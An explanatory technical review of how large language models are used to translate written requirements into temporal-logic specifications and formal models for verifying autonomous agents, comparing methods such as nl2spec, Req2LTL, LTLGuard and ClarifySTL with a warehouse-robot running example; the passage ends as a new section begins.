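# Using large language models to formally verify the decisions of autonomous agents

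## What is verified, and where language models come in

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers apply it to security protocols, business processes and safety-critical software. It can also be applied to the decisions of an autonomous agent, which is a robot, vehicle or software assistant that chooses its own actions. For example, a proof might show that a warehouse robot never accepts a job while its battery is low, or that an unmanned aircraft turns right when another aircraft approaches head-on.

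A proof of this kind needs two texts that a computer can process. The *specification* states the requirement as a formula in a logic, and the *formal model* describes mathematically the agent's possible states and the steps between them. Writing either takes training that most engineers lack. In *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) name that expertise and the hours of manual work as the two obstacles to wider use in industry. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft both texts. A separate program, the *model checker*, still searches every behaviour of the formal model for one that breaks the specification. How far can the resulting proof be trusted if a language model wrote the specification or the formal model?

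### Decisions and their effects

No formal model covers everything about a robot, its motors and the building around it. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) therefore proposes separating the part that makes decisions from the rest. In an unmanned aircraft, a high-level decision-maker picks the destination, the autopilot flies there, and the decision-maker steps in again only if a fault or something unexpected occurs. Engineers can already check the rest of the aircraft by testing the hardware and analysing the autopilot with control theory. The decision-maker is better suited to logic because it works with a small number of distinct facts. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) describes a satellite whose control system handles a fuel pressure of 65.3, while its decision-maker receives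 only something like "a thruster is broken".

The traditional safety claim is that nothing bad ever happens. With this separation, Fisher and colleagues instead claim that the agent never chooses a course of action that it believes will lead to something bad. They defend this weaker claim on two grounds. Nobody can have an exact model of the real world, so a proof about real effects would rest on assumptions hidden in the model. People also judge a human pilot in much the same way, by whether the pilot made the safest choice given the information available. However, an agent with a broken sensor can pass verification and may then do something dangerous because its beliefs are false, so the accuracy of those beliefs needs a separate analysis.

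### A warehouse robot with four states

Take a warehouse robot that carries out jobs and recharges when its battery runs low. Its decision-maker, much simplified, has four states.

| State | Situation | Label | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | free to take a job | none | working |
| working | has accepted a job | accept | idle, waiting |
| waiting | battery low, waiting for a charger | low | waiting, charging |
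| charging | at the charger | charge | idle |

This table is already a complete formal model. *Model Checking of vGOAL* (Yang and Holvoet, 2024) gives the textbook definition of this kind of model, called a *transition system*. Apart from some parts that the robot does not need, a transition system consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states (here only idle), a set of transitions from one state to another, and a labelling function. The labels are *atomic propositions*, basic yes-or-no facts such as "the battery is low", and the function assigns to each state the ones that are true there. A behaviour of the robot is any endless sequence of states that starts in idle and follows the transitions, for example idle, working, idle, working, waiting, waiting, charging, idle and so on. The robot has infinitely many behaviours, although it has only four states.

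Specifications about such sequences are commonly written in *linear temporal logic*, or LTL. It takes the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", → for "if … then") and adds operators for time:

- G p, "always": p holds in the present state and in every later one.
- F p, "eventually": p holds now or in some later state.
- X p, "next": p holds in the state that comes immediately after this one.
- p U q, "until": q holds now or in some later state, and p holds in every state before that.
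- p W q, "weak until": the same, but without the promise that q ever comes. If q never comes, p has to hold forever.

The requirement that the robot never accepts a job while its battery is low becomes G(low → ¬accept). In idle, working and charging, the battery is not low, so the "if" part is false and the implication holds, even though the robot has accepted a job in working. In waiting, the battery is low but the label accept is absent, so the implication holds there too. Every behaviour consists only of these four states, so the formula is true of all behaviours.

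Of the four states, only waiting really tested the formula. The table also contains the assumption that no state is labeled both accept and low, so in this formal model a robot whose battery runs low in the middle of a job has left the working state by the time the label low appears. Checking the table cannot show whether the actual robot in the warehouse does that.

Suppose the manager instead wants a robot with a low battery to accept no jobs until it charges. The English word "until" fits both the weak operator W and the strong operator U, which also requires that the robot eventually charges, so whoever writes the formula has to decide which one the manager meant. With W, the specification G(low → (¬accept W charge)) holds. With U, G(low → (¬accept U charge)) fails, and a model checker would return a *counterexample*, a behaviour that breaks the specification: idle, working, then waiting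 forever. The robot never accepts a job, but it never charges either, because no charger becomes free. G(low → F charge) fails for the same reason. G(low → X charge) fails after only two waits in a row.

Visiting each state is not enough to check a specification about the order of events. The usual method turns the negation of the specification into a small automaton that accepts exactly the sequences that violate it, runs this automaton alongside the formal model, and searches for a sequence that both allow. Because the number of states is finite, the search only needs to consider violating sequences that end in a loop, like the endless waiting above, so it terminates.

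Logicians write a successful result as M ⊨ φ, which means that the formal model M satisfies the formula φ. The proof does not establish that φ captures what the manager wanted or that M describes the actual robot, and each of those claims needs separate evidence.

### Agents programmed with beliefs, goals and intentions

Researchers were verifying agents' decisions well before language models could help, mostly with agents whose reasons are explicit in their code. In the *belief-desire-intention* (BDI) approach, an agent's program keeps a list of beliefs (its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). These terms refer to entries in the program's memory, which a checker can look up.

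Gwendolen is a programming language for such agents. Programmers write plans, each with a trigger, a condition on the agent's beliefs and a list of things to do. A plan for the warehouse robot might read `+job : { ~B low } <- accept_job`, meaning that when a job comes in and the robot does not believe its battery is low, it accepts the job.

The model checker for these programs is AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder). Gwendolen runs on Java, and AJPF runs the agent inside a modified Java virtual machine that can back up and try every possible execution. Its specifications are LTL formulas with extra operators for the agent's mental state, such as B for "the agent believes". According to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022), the main advantage is that AJPF checks the program code that the agent will run in operation. This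 avoids the mistakes people could make when writing a separate formal model of the agent.

Verification still requires some description of the agent's surroundings, which Dennis and colleagues keep as crude as possible. In their example, a robot searches rubble for survivors. Each time it checks its sensors, it either sees a human or does not, and AJPF explores both possibilities. Under those conditions they proved that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty. To prove the stronger conclusion that the robot will actually find the human on a three-by-three grid, they had to assume that the sensors are accurate, the motors work, and the human stays still. The proof fails without the last assumption, but all three are at least stated explicitly, so a sceptic can dispute them.

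Failed proofs have also revealed faults. While trying to prove that a satellite would always return to its path, Fisher and colleagues found that a request arriving at the wrong moment could make the satellite try to move to two places at once.

Checking the real program is slow. Yang and Holvoet cite a comparison in which AJPF took 9 hours to check a property that SPIN, a conventional model checker, checked in 65 seconds. They instead translate the agent program automatically into a transition system and run a fast checker on that. The translation must be *faithful*, which means it preserves the program's meaning, and they prove mathematically that it is. If a language model does the translation instead, checking is still fast, but the proof no longer applies.

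AJPF also doesn't check whether the formula matches the rule it is meant to express, and even translation by hand is imperfect. One of the British Rules of the Air that Fisher and colleagues verified requires two aircraft approaching head-on, where there is danger of collision, to alter course to the right. Their formula is G(B objectIsApproaching → B direction(right)). It omits the danger of collision and replaces "alter course" with a belief about the present direction. Both simplifications are reasonable, but the proof applies to the simplified rule.

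### FRET and restricted English

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) helps engineers write the formula by restricting the English they start from. They write requirements in a structured language called FRETISH, whose sentences have fixed fields: the scope (the modes of operation in which the requirement applies), a condition, the component concerned, the word "shall", the timing and the response. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2025) gives a minimal example from an inspection rover: "Rover shall always satisfy battery > 0".

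FRET then translates the FRETISH sentence into logic mechanically, and this step is highly reliable. The sentence's scope, condition and timing select a template with its own formula, so the same sentence always yields the same result. In *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) count 8 × 2 × 10 = 160 templates in the classic tool, and their extension to probabilities and a further kind of condition brings the total to 560. They proved that the new formulas are well formed and compared their meaning with an independent reference program on more than 7,000 generated test models.

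When a requirement is translated from ordinary English into FRETISH, differences in wording that an English reader would hardly notice can change its meaning. The warehouse requirement can be written as "whenever low Robot shall immediately satisfy !accept", where the exclamation mark stands for "not", and this gives G(low → ¬accept). Replacing "whenever" with "if" changes the meaning, because "if" in FRETISH refers only to the moment at which the condition becomes true. A robot that refused a job just as its battery ran low, and accepted one a minute later with the battery still low, would satisfy the "if" version but violate the "whenever" version. Without "immediately", FRET defaults to "eventually", which lets the robot accept jobs on a low battery as long as it stops at some point.

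People also have to supply facts missing from the English requirements. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, turned 146 requirements for a robot that helps people dress into 117 distinct requirements in FRETISH. The work took ten weeks, including about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot to clear up ambiguities. "Timely" became "within 5 ticks" in one requirement and "within 30 seconds" in another, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9. These numbers came from the expert's laboratory experience, so a human or machine translator with only the text would have had to guess them.

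### Safe-ROS: from a sentence to a moving robot

Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, used these tools together on a four-wheeled robot meant for inspecting nuclear sites. Ordinary, unverified navigation software drives the robot. A small Gwendolen agent runs alongside it, and its only task is to stop the robot immediately when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm. The agent has a single plan, which sends the stop command and adds the belief stopped when the agent acquires the belief too_close.

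FRET's formula for the requirement was G(too_close → F stopped), which replaces "immediately" with "eventually". AJPF has no X operator and cannot express explicit times, so the team chose the weaker timing and acknowledged it. A robot that stopped an hour after reaching the wall would satisfy the formula. The version AJPF confirmed is weaker still because it concerns the agent's beliefs. Whenever the agent believes it is too close, it eventually believes it has stopped.

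The proof shows little more than that the program carries out its one plan, because the plan itself adds the belief `stopped` right after the command. The proof may also be a *vacuous pass*, meaning that the formula holds only because its trigger never occurs. The verification environment printed in the paper randomly supplies the perception `stopped`, but no line in it supplies `too_close`, so the pass is vacuous unless some other part of the code does.

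Besides using AJPF, Benjumea and colleagues used Dafny, a language with built-in proof checking, to write a version of the program that relays speed commands to the wheels. They proved that this version outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is in force. Then they put obstacles in front of the physical robot, some of them while it was moving, and it stopped every time. These tests are stronger evidence that the robot stops than the model checking is. The team also points out that a robot stopped beside a hazard is not necessarily safe.

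### The work now given to language models

People have since tried to use language models for every step described so far that needed a skilled person. Newcomb and Ochoa reviewed 34 peer-reviewed studies, published between 2022 and April 2026, on using language models to write formal models and less formal design diagrams, or to support model checking in other ways.

Writing specifications is the most direct of these jobs. Newcomb (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six current language models 15 requirements in ordinary English and a few worked examples, with no special training, and collected 450 candidate formulas. Other researchers use language models to propose properties that developers overlooked.

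Writing the formal model is a larger task. In *PAT-Agent* (2025), one language model extracts the constants, variables, actions and conditions from an English description and arranges them into a plan, and a second turns the plan into code for the model checker PAT. In one study in the review, the language model writes both the formal model of an agent's plan and the LTL formula to check it against.

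The language model's last job is repair, which starts when the check fails and the system passes back the counterexample. The language model then revises its work and tries again. In PAT-Agent, the language model repairs the formal model. This is sound if engineers then build the agent from the corrected version. If the agent already exists, the edit improves only its description, so the agent itself needs the same correction, for instance in the plan it follows.

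Newcomb and Ochoa generally find that language models handle syntax well but struggle with *semantic correctness*, which means producing a formula or formal model that means what the English means. This is awkward because a model checker immediately rejects a malformed formula but accepts a well-formed one with the wrong meaning, and may well prove it.

In all of these uses, the language model helps the engineer, and the deployed agent is a separate program. When the language model itself makes the decisions, it has no list of readable plans for a tool like AJPF to explore. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) define the problem for such agents as checking whether a single plan, a finite sequence of actions, satisfies the formula before, during or after its execution. A proof of this kind covers only that plan, whereas the proof about the warehouse robot covered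 every behaviour in its formal model. The same language model may write a different plan the next time it gets the same task.

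## Translating a written requirement into temporal logic

Suppose a warehouse manager writes this rule for a robot: "When the battery is low, the robot must charge before it takes another job." At least four formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) could plausibly translate it.

- A, G(low → F charge): whenever the battery is low, the robot charges then or at some later time. This fits a reader who takes "must charge" as the whole point. The word "before" has disappeared, so the robot may do ten more jobs first.
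- B, G(low → X charge): whenever the battery is low, the robot is charging in the very next state. This fits a manager who means "at once", although the length of one step depends on the formal model.
- C, G(low → (¬accept U charge)): once the battery is low, the robot accepts no job until it charges, and it does eventually charge. This fits a reader who takes both "must charge" and "before" literally.
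- D, G(low → (¬accept W charge)): the robot accepts no job until it charges, but it may never charge. This fits a reader who hears a rule about jobs: no charge, no job.

C is equivalent to A and D together. B is stricter than A about charging but does not cover jobs, so a robot could accept a job in the state where its battery runs low and still satisfy B by charging in the next state.

The choice decides the outcome of the check: the four-state warehouse robot satisfies only D.

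Most readers would probably choose C or D, and specialists disagree over similar cases. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) write the pattern "avoid one thing until another" with U, and note that a 1999 catalogue by Dwyer and colleagues uses W. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) find three readings of "every request is followed by a grant": the grant may come in the same step, in the next step, or at any later time. The right reading depends on what the writer meant. Published accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with a reading that some expert chose.

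### Direct prompting

The simplest method is to give a language model the written requirement and ask for the formula, with or without a few worked examples. This needs no training data and works with any wording.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification*, tested this translation on 112 requirements from two spacecraft systems, one that tracks the Sun and one that controls the thrusters. Without examples, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, translated 49 (43.8%) correctly. It found 98.5% of the atomic propositions in the correct formulas, so it usually identified the relevant facts and made its mistakes in combining them.

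One of their examples turns on the word "unless". While the spacecraft computes its angles from two inertial modules, it must use a weighted average of the two, unless it switches to a single module or regains GPS. With ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or", the two translations are, in simplified form:

- GPT-4o: G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average)
- Reference: G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps)))

Ma and colleagues count the first as an error because it flattens the exception into one long condition. But the strong until in the reference formula requires that the spacecraft eventually drops to one module or regains GPS. A spacecraft that used both modules forever without regaining GPS would violate that formula, although the English does not require either event. On a plain reading of "unless", GPT-4o's formula is arguably better. Some of the 63 errors may be similar disagreements, but outsiders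 cannot count them because the requirements are confidential.

Newer language models do better, at least on a small test. In Newcomb's test of six of them on 15 requirements, accuracy on a single attempt ranged from 0.63 for GPT-5 mini to 0.83 for GPT-5.2, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.75 and Gemini 3 Pro at 0.81. Given five attempts, each language model produced at least one correct formula for 13 or 14 of the requirements, but this helps only if someone can identify the correct one. With only 15 requirements, small differences in accuracy are weak evidence that one language model is better than another.

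Only two of the errors in the 450 formulas were syntax errors. Newcomb counted 32 cases in which the formula left out part of the requirement, 29 in which it contained a badly formed proposition, and 23 in which it could be true while the system broke the requirement.

Language models mistranslated one requirement, which permits a manual override except under two conditions, in 83% of attempts. They tended to write the implication in the wrong direction. The same mistake with the warehouse robot would turn "the robot may take jobs except when its battery is low" into G(¬low → accept). This formula allows the robot to accept jobs when its battery is low, and forces it to accept a job whenever its battery is not low. The correct formula is G(low → ¬accept).

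### Editing sub-formulas and filling in templates

nl2spec, which Cosler and colleagues published in 2023, shows where each part of the formula came from so that a user can repair such a mistake without rewriting the whole formula. As Newcomb describes it, the language model returns the formula and a dictionary that pairs fragments of the sentence with fragments of logic. For the manager's rule, one entry might pair "charge before it takes another job" with ¬accept U charge. A user who wants D changes U to W in that entry, and nl2spec prompts the language model again with the correction.

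Cosler and colleagues tested this on 36 deliberately hard sentences, and Andresel and colleagues reprint the scores. User edits raised the number of correct formulas from 16 to 31 with Codex, an early OpenAI language model, and from 12 to 21 with GPT-3.5. A formula counted as correct only if it matched the expert's intended reading, so much of the gain may come from users supplying a meaning the sentence left open. The method still relies on a user who can tell the operators U and W apart.

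NL2LTL, by Fuggitti and Chakraborti (2023), selects the template that best matches the sentence from a library of common requirements and fills its slots with propositions, rather than writing a new formula. Filters then rank the candidates, taking into account which ones conflict with or already cover others. A "response" template, G(p → F q), would turn the manager's rule into A.

Experts write the templates in advance, so every result is well formed and uses operators an expert chose deliberately. The weakness is coverage, because a library would need a separate template for each combination of nested patterns, such as the "avoid until" pattern inside a "whenever" pattern in C and D. NL2LTL got one of the 36 hard sentences right. That version used an older language classifier, so a newer language model might choose templates better, but it could not choose one that the library lacks.

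### Placeholders and grammar

Requirements for a warehouse robot and for a traffic light use different words but often have the same logical structure. *Lifting* replaces the concrete phrases with placeholders, so a translator needs to learn only the structure. The manager's rule becomes something like "when prop_1, the robot must prop_2 before it prop_3". After translation, the program puts the original propositions back.

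In NL2TL, by Chen and colleagues (2023), a general language model does the lifting, which means replacing specific phrases with placeholders. T5, a much smaller model trained on pairs of sentences and formulas, then does the translation. T5 can learn from examples in one field and work in another, but an error in lifting makes the translation wrong. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o dropping the word "eventually" while inserting placeholders, because it rewrites the sentence to sound more natural. Without that word, nothing in the sentence tells the translator to include F, the operator for "eventually".

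GraFT leaves the requirement as written and uses a small language model to label each word 0 if it belongs to no proposition, 1 if it belongs to the first, and so on. In "Redirect the asset near 24th avenue. Follow if it leaves there", the words "asset" and "it" get the same number because they refer to the same thing.

GraFT also restricts the translation step. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v and converts the scores to probabilities:

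p(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z_u), summed over all tokens u.

GraFT sums only over the tokens that the grammar of temporal logic permits at that point, between 1 and 20 out of 32,182, and sets the probability of all others to zero. After "G(low →", for example, the next token can be a proposition or an operator such as F, but not a closing bracket. English and colleagues apply the restriction during training too. Because the sum then has fewer terms, the probability of the correct token cannot fall, so the training error cannot be larger than it would be without the restriction. Across three test sets, GraFT improved accuracy over earlier systems by 5.49% on average, and by 14.06% on fields absent from its training data.

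Checking the grammar cannot show which formula the manager meant, because all four candidates are grammatical. Andresel and colleagues' results with LTLGuard show how little enforcing the grammar helps a model get the meaning right. LTLGuard helps small language models, which a company can run on its own computers, translate requirements without further training. It adds stored examples that resemble the new requirement to the prompt, restricts the output to the grammar, and returns any parser error to the model for another attempt. The table gives the percentage of formulas with the correct meaning on 70 test requirements.

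| Language model | Alone | Grammar in the prompt and restricted output | Best version of LTLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.5 | 50.0 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 31.4 | 27.1 | 67.1 |
| Phi-3-mini-4B | 24.2 | 15.7 | 64.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.1 | 5.7 | 40.0 |

With Mistral-Nemo, the grammar measures raised the share of well-formed formulas from 51.4% to 85.7% but lowered the share with the right meaning. Putting the grammar in the prompt seems to have caused most of that drop, since accuracy was even lower when it was the only measure used. The large gains came when LTLGuard added similar examples.

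Accuracy depends heavily on how similar the stored examples are to the sentence being translated. On the 36 hard sentences from nl2spec, LTLGuard with Qwen2.5-14B scored 75.0%. Fifteen of those sentences shared a template with a stored example, and accuracy fell to 50.0% when Andresel and colleagues removed the overlap. The examples can also determine how an ambiguous sentence is translated. "Whenever a and b do not hold" may mean that neither holds or that they do not both hold, and LTLGuard followed whichever reading the stored example used. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, for instance by storing an example that translates "before" with W, but a mistake in a careless example would also carry over into new translations.

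LTLGuard also checks whether a set of formulas can all be true together. Andresel and colleagues gave it three conflicting requirements: that every request must be granted, that no request shall be granted, and that some request will be made. LTLGuard mistranslated the second as "no request is ever made", and the check reported a conflict with the third. The original requirements do conflict, but the conflict it reported came from the mistranslation. The check would not detect a mistaken choice between C and D, because both formulas can be true of the same robot.

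### Splitting a requirement into parts

To address GPT-4o's errors, Ma and colleagues' Req2LTL has the language model break a requirement into parts and a conventional program write the formula. The language model first identifies the overall scope, such as "always" or "in navigation mode". It then splits the remaining clause at each temporal word and each "if", "and" or "or" until only atomic propositions remain, which produces a tree. In the tree for the manager's rule, "always" would be at the top and "if … then" below it, with "battery low" on one branch and the relation between jobs and charging on the other. The program checks that the tree is well formed and translates it into LTL by fixed rules.

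The next table compares the methods, all running on GPT-4o. The short sentences are robot navigation commands in which placeholders already replace the propositions.

| Method | Short navigation commands | 112 aerospace requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | not reported | 43.8% |
| NL2LTL | 89.9% | 55.4% |
| nl2spec | 89.7% | 56.3% |
| NL2TL | 96.5% | 65.2% |
| Req2LTL | 94.5% | 88.4% |

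The comparison uses NL2TL as a way of prompting GPT-4o, without its small trained translator, so it does not test the original design. Still, methods that perform almost equally well on short commands perform very differently on industrial text. The aerospace requirements average 43.7 tokens, compared with 15.3 in the academic test sets, and 63% of them have at least two layers of nesting, compared with 10% in the academic sets.

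Both the tree and the step-by-step construction contribute to accuracy, which fell to 65.2% when the language model wrote LTL directly, without the tree, and to 58.9% when it had to produce the whole tree at once. The method also raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, from 34.8% to 86.6%. It is unclear whether splitting would help current models as much, since they make fewer mistakes to begin with.

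Ma and colleagues attribute the 13 remaining errors to ambiguous or incomplete requirements. One requirement says the control system must start adjusting its heading "as soon as possible" after a command. Req2LTL wrote F, as in A, and the experts wanted X, as in B. F allows any delay, while X requires the adjustment in the next step even if the system needs two steps, so neither quite matches the English. Engineers corrected all 13 errors within ten minutes by editing a diagram of the tree, because they knew the systems and could supply the missing information.

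### Asking the user

If a requirement is missing information, a tool can ask for it. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons to ask. A requirement may be *vague*, leaving out something such as a number or a deadline, or *ambiguous*, with two or more plausible meanings. The tool translates requirements into signal temporal logic (STL), which adds measured quantities and time limits to LTL. In STL, F[0,30] means "at some point within the next 30 seconds".

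ClarifySTL first runs a language model trained to spot vagueness about times, numbers or conditions. If the model finds any, a second component writes a question, and the tool adds the user's answer to the requirement and checks again. Once the requirement is no longer vague, the tool checks for ambiguity. It generates several candidate formulas, translates them back into English, compares them with the original sentence and asks the user about the differences. For the manager's rule, a good question would be whether the robot may stand idle forever if no charger becomes free. The answer would distinguish C from D without the manager having to read any logic.

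On two established test sets, ClarifySTL's accuracy for complete formulas was 13.92% and 12.57% higher than that of the best earlier system. In a human evaluation, it clarified 93.8% of the defective requirements. Part of its accuracy advantage comes from the extra information it gets by asking questions instead of guessing.

A clear requirement can still lead to a wrong formula, and the paper's own worked example seems to be such a case. The user states that if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, a second signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. ClarifySTL asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. Both questions are good ones. The final formula is:

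F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

STL evaluates both halves of this formula from second 0, so the second half covers seconds 0 to 30 even if x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at second 100. The formula also requires x₂ to stay below 0.5, whereas the user wanted it to fall by 0.5. The user answered every question, but the formula produced in the last step reflects neither answer.

### Asking for help when uncertain, and declining to answer

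Users will not answer questions about every sentence, so it would help to know which translations are doubtful. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one operator or proposition at a time. At each step, it queries a language model several times for the next element and uses the frequency of each answer as a rough measure of confidence.

Language models often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so these frequencies need calibration. A statistical method called *conformal prediction* uses tasks whose correct formulas are known to find a cut-off low enough that the correct answers clear it in, say, 95% of cases. For a new task, every answer above the cut-off becomes a candidate. If there is only one, the system uses it. If there are several, a second language model produces its own set of candidates, and the system keeps only the answers that appear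 in both sets. If several still remain, the user chooses. The translation stops if no answer is left or the user finds none of the options correct.

The resulting guarantee has the form

P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α,

where ξ is the task in English, φ the finished formula, ≡ means that they have the same meaning, and α is the error rate that the user is willing to accept. The probability is an average over tasks drawn from the same source as the calibration tasks. It does not apply to any particular sentence. With α at 5%, a translator could be right on every simple command and wrong on half of the sentences containing "before", provided such sentences make up no more than a tenth of the tasks. A system calibrated on commands like "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" has no guarantee for the warehouse manager's safety rules. The guarantee also depends on the user choosing correctly when asked.

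Within those limits, the method works well. In one setting it reached 99% success while rarely consulting the user. In another comparison, adding the second language model cut the share of formulas needing the user's help from 36.5% to 4%. Sundarsingh and colleagues also report strong results on tasks unlike the calibration set, but the theorem does not apply to those tasks, so the evidence for them is experimental.

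A system can also withhold translations that seem doubtful. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores any finished translation for suspicion. The score rises if the formula, translated back into English, does not match the original requirement, and also if repeated attempts produce formulas with different meanings. The system withholds every translation that scores above a threshold, which it chooses from known examples to keep the probability that a translation is both accepted and wrong below a limit α.

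That limit is a share of all requirements, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher. If α is 5% and the system accepts only a fifth of the requirements, up to a quarter of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

The system can accept more translations if its score separates right ones from wrong ones well. For STL formulas written by GPT-5.2, either signal alone gave a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen wrong translation than to a randomly chosen right one only about 65% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The figure was about 87% for another logic and a specially trained translator. Comparing repeated attempts is also a poor way to check the choice between C and D if the language model picks the same one every time.

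### Translation on a robot's own computer

Some robots receive new instructions while they work and have no connection to a data centre. In November 2026, Schön and colleagues asked whether such a robot needs a language model that generates text. Their translator has 421 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model has, and only picks answers from given options.

In the fast version, an expert prepares a fixed list of questions about the requirements the robot may receive, such as whether the instruction names a place to visit, which place it names, and whether the robot must avoid anything. The translator answers all of them in a single pass, and a program assembles the formula from templates. According to Schön and colleagues, the accuracy of this design equals the share of intended formulas that the list can express, multiplied by the share of those that the translator gets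 right. On one test set, the list covered 674 of 678 formulas.

A slower version handles nested formulas by building them from the top down, filling each open position at one level before moving to the next. Formula C takes five passes, which add G, then →, then low and U together, then ¬ and charge, and finally accept. The result is always well formed.

| Translator | Robot tasks | Formula structures absent from training | Commands for a mine rover |
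|---|---|---|---|
| Schön and colleagues | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, trained on the same data | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |

On a laptop, the fast version translated a mine-rover command in 0.06 seconds, compared with 0.59 seconds for the small language model, and used less than a tenth of the energy. The fast version took 1.3 seconds on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. The slower version took longer than the small language model on both machines.

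A few seconds hardly matter to an engineer who verifies a robot before it leaves the factory, so the last two rows are more informative. Even recent large language models disagreed with the reference on about a quarter of the unfamiliar formula structures. Each model was tested in a single run. GPT-6 Astra used low reasoning effort, so more effort might improve its score.

### What a team of agents can enforce

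LTL describes what happens along a behaviour. Suppose the warehouse has two robots and one charger, and the manager wants to know whether Robot 1 can make sure it gets to charge, whatever Robot 2 does. LTL has no operator for "can make sure". *Alternating-time temporal logic* (ATL) adds one, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩, where A is a group of agents.

The formal model for ATL is a kind of game in which every agent chooses an action in each state, and the actions together determine the next state. A strategy specifies an agent's action after any history of states. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p is true in a state if the agents in A have strategies such that, whatever the others do, p holds in that state and every later one. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q) work the same way. In ATL each temporal operator needs its own ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ directly in front of it, while the richer logic ATL* allows the two to be combined freely.

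If Robot 2 can occupy the charger forever, the formula ⟨⟨Robot1⟩⟩F charge_1 is false. The formula ⟨⟨Robot1, Robot2⟩⟩F charge_1 may still be true, because the two robots together can arrange for Robot 1 to have a turn. A translator therefore has to identify the right group of agents as well as the right temporal operator.

Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) built a data set for this task in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*. Two experts wrote 1,100 pairs of English sentences and formulas by hand, and many of the sentences have awkward grammar. In one such sentence, a drone can guarantee its eventual return to base "and the rover can too", so the translator has to infer what the rover can do.

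They trained four small language models on 765 of the pairs and tested them on 218 others. The best, Qwen-Coder with 7 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of 0.84, up from 0.46 without the training. GPT-5.4, given a few examples but no special training, reached 0.86. With 218 test sentences the margin of error is about 0.06, so the difference between the two could be due to chance. A company with confidential requirements can therefore use a small language model on its own computers with no apparent loss of accuracy on this kind of text.

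Both models did worse on the 31 test sentences with more than one accepted reading, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 and Qwen-Coder 0.63. One such sentence is "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." It can mean that each rover can do this alone or that the rovers can do it only as a team, and a correct answer had to give a formula for each reading. The paper's appendix describes a third reading, in which there is one particular hazardous area that every rover can avoid, but the reference answer has no formula for it, even though the test was designed around ambiguity.

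These scores come from another language model acting as judge. A correct translation may look different from the reference formula, so comparing their text is too strict. Aruta and colleagues instead asked six language models whether each translation preserved the meaning. They then had two human experts label 599 translations. The experts agreed with each other on 99.5% of them, but the language models agreed with the experts far less often.

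| Judge | Agreement with the experts | Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's κ) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.8% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.7% | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 59.4% | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.9% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7% | 0.16 |

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance. The sample was chosen to include many translations on which the judges disagreed, so agreement on ordinary ones is probably higher.

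Aruta and colleagues conclude that the language models that write the best translations are the least reliable at judging them. GPT-5.4 wrote the best translations but was among the worst judges. It gave its own translations a score of 0.63, while Llama gave them 0.86. The evidence for a general rule is thin, though, because only two of the six judges also translated, and Gemma, an older and smaller model, judged about as badly as GPT-5.4.

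The errors arose because GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 rejected translations that merely renamed a proposition, such as `patient_discharged` for `discharged`, although the instructions told them to accept such changes. When both rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and disagreed 26 times. The two GPT models were too strict in judging meaning, but a model checker does require exact names. If the formal model contains only `discharged`, a formula about `patient_discharged` refers to nothing in it.

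## Connecting the formula to the agent's own states and actions

A formula that uses a name missing from the formal model is easy to spot, while a proposition that exists in the model but stands for the wrong fact is harder to notice.

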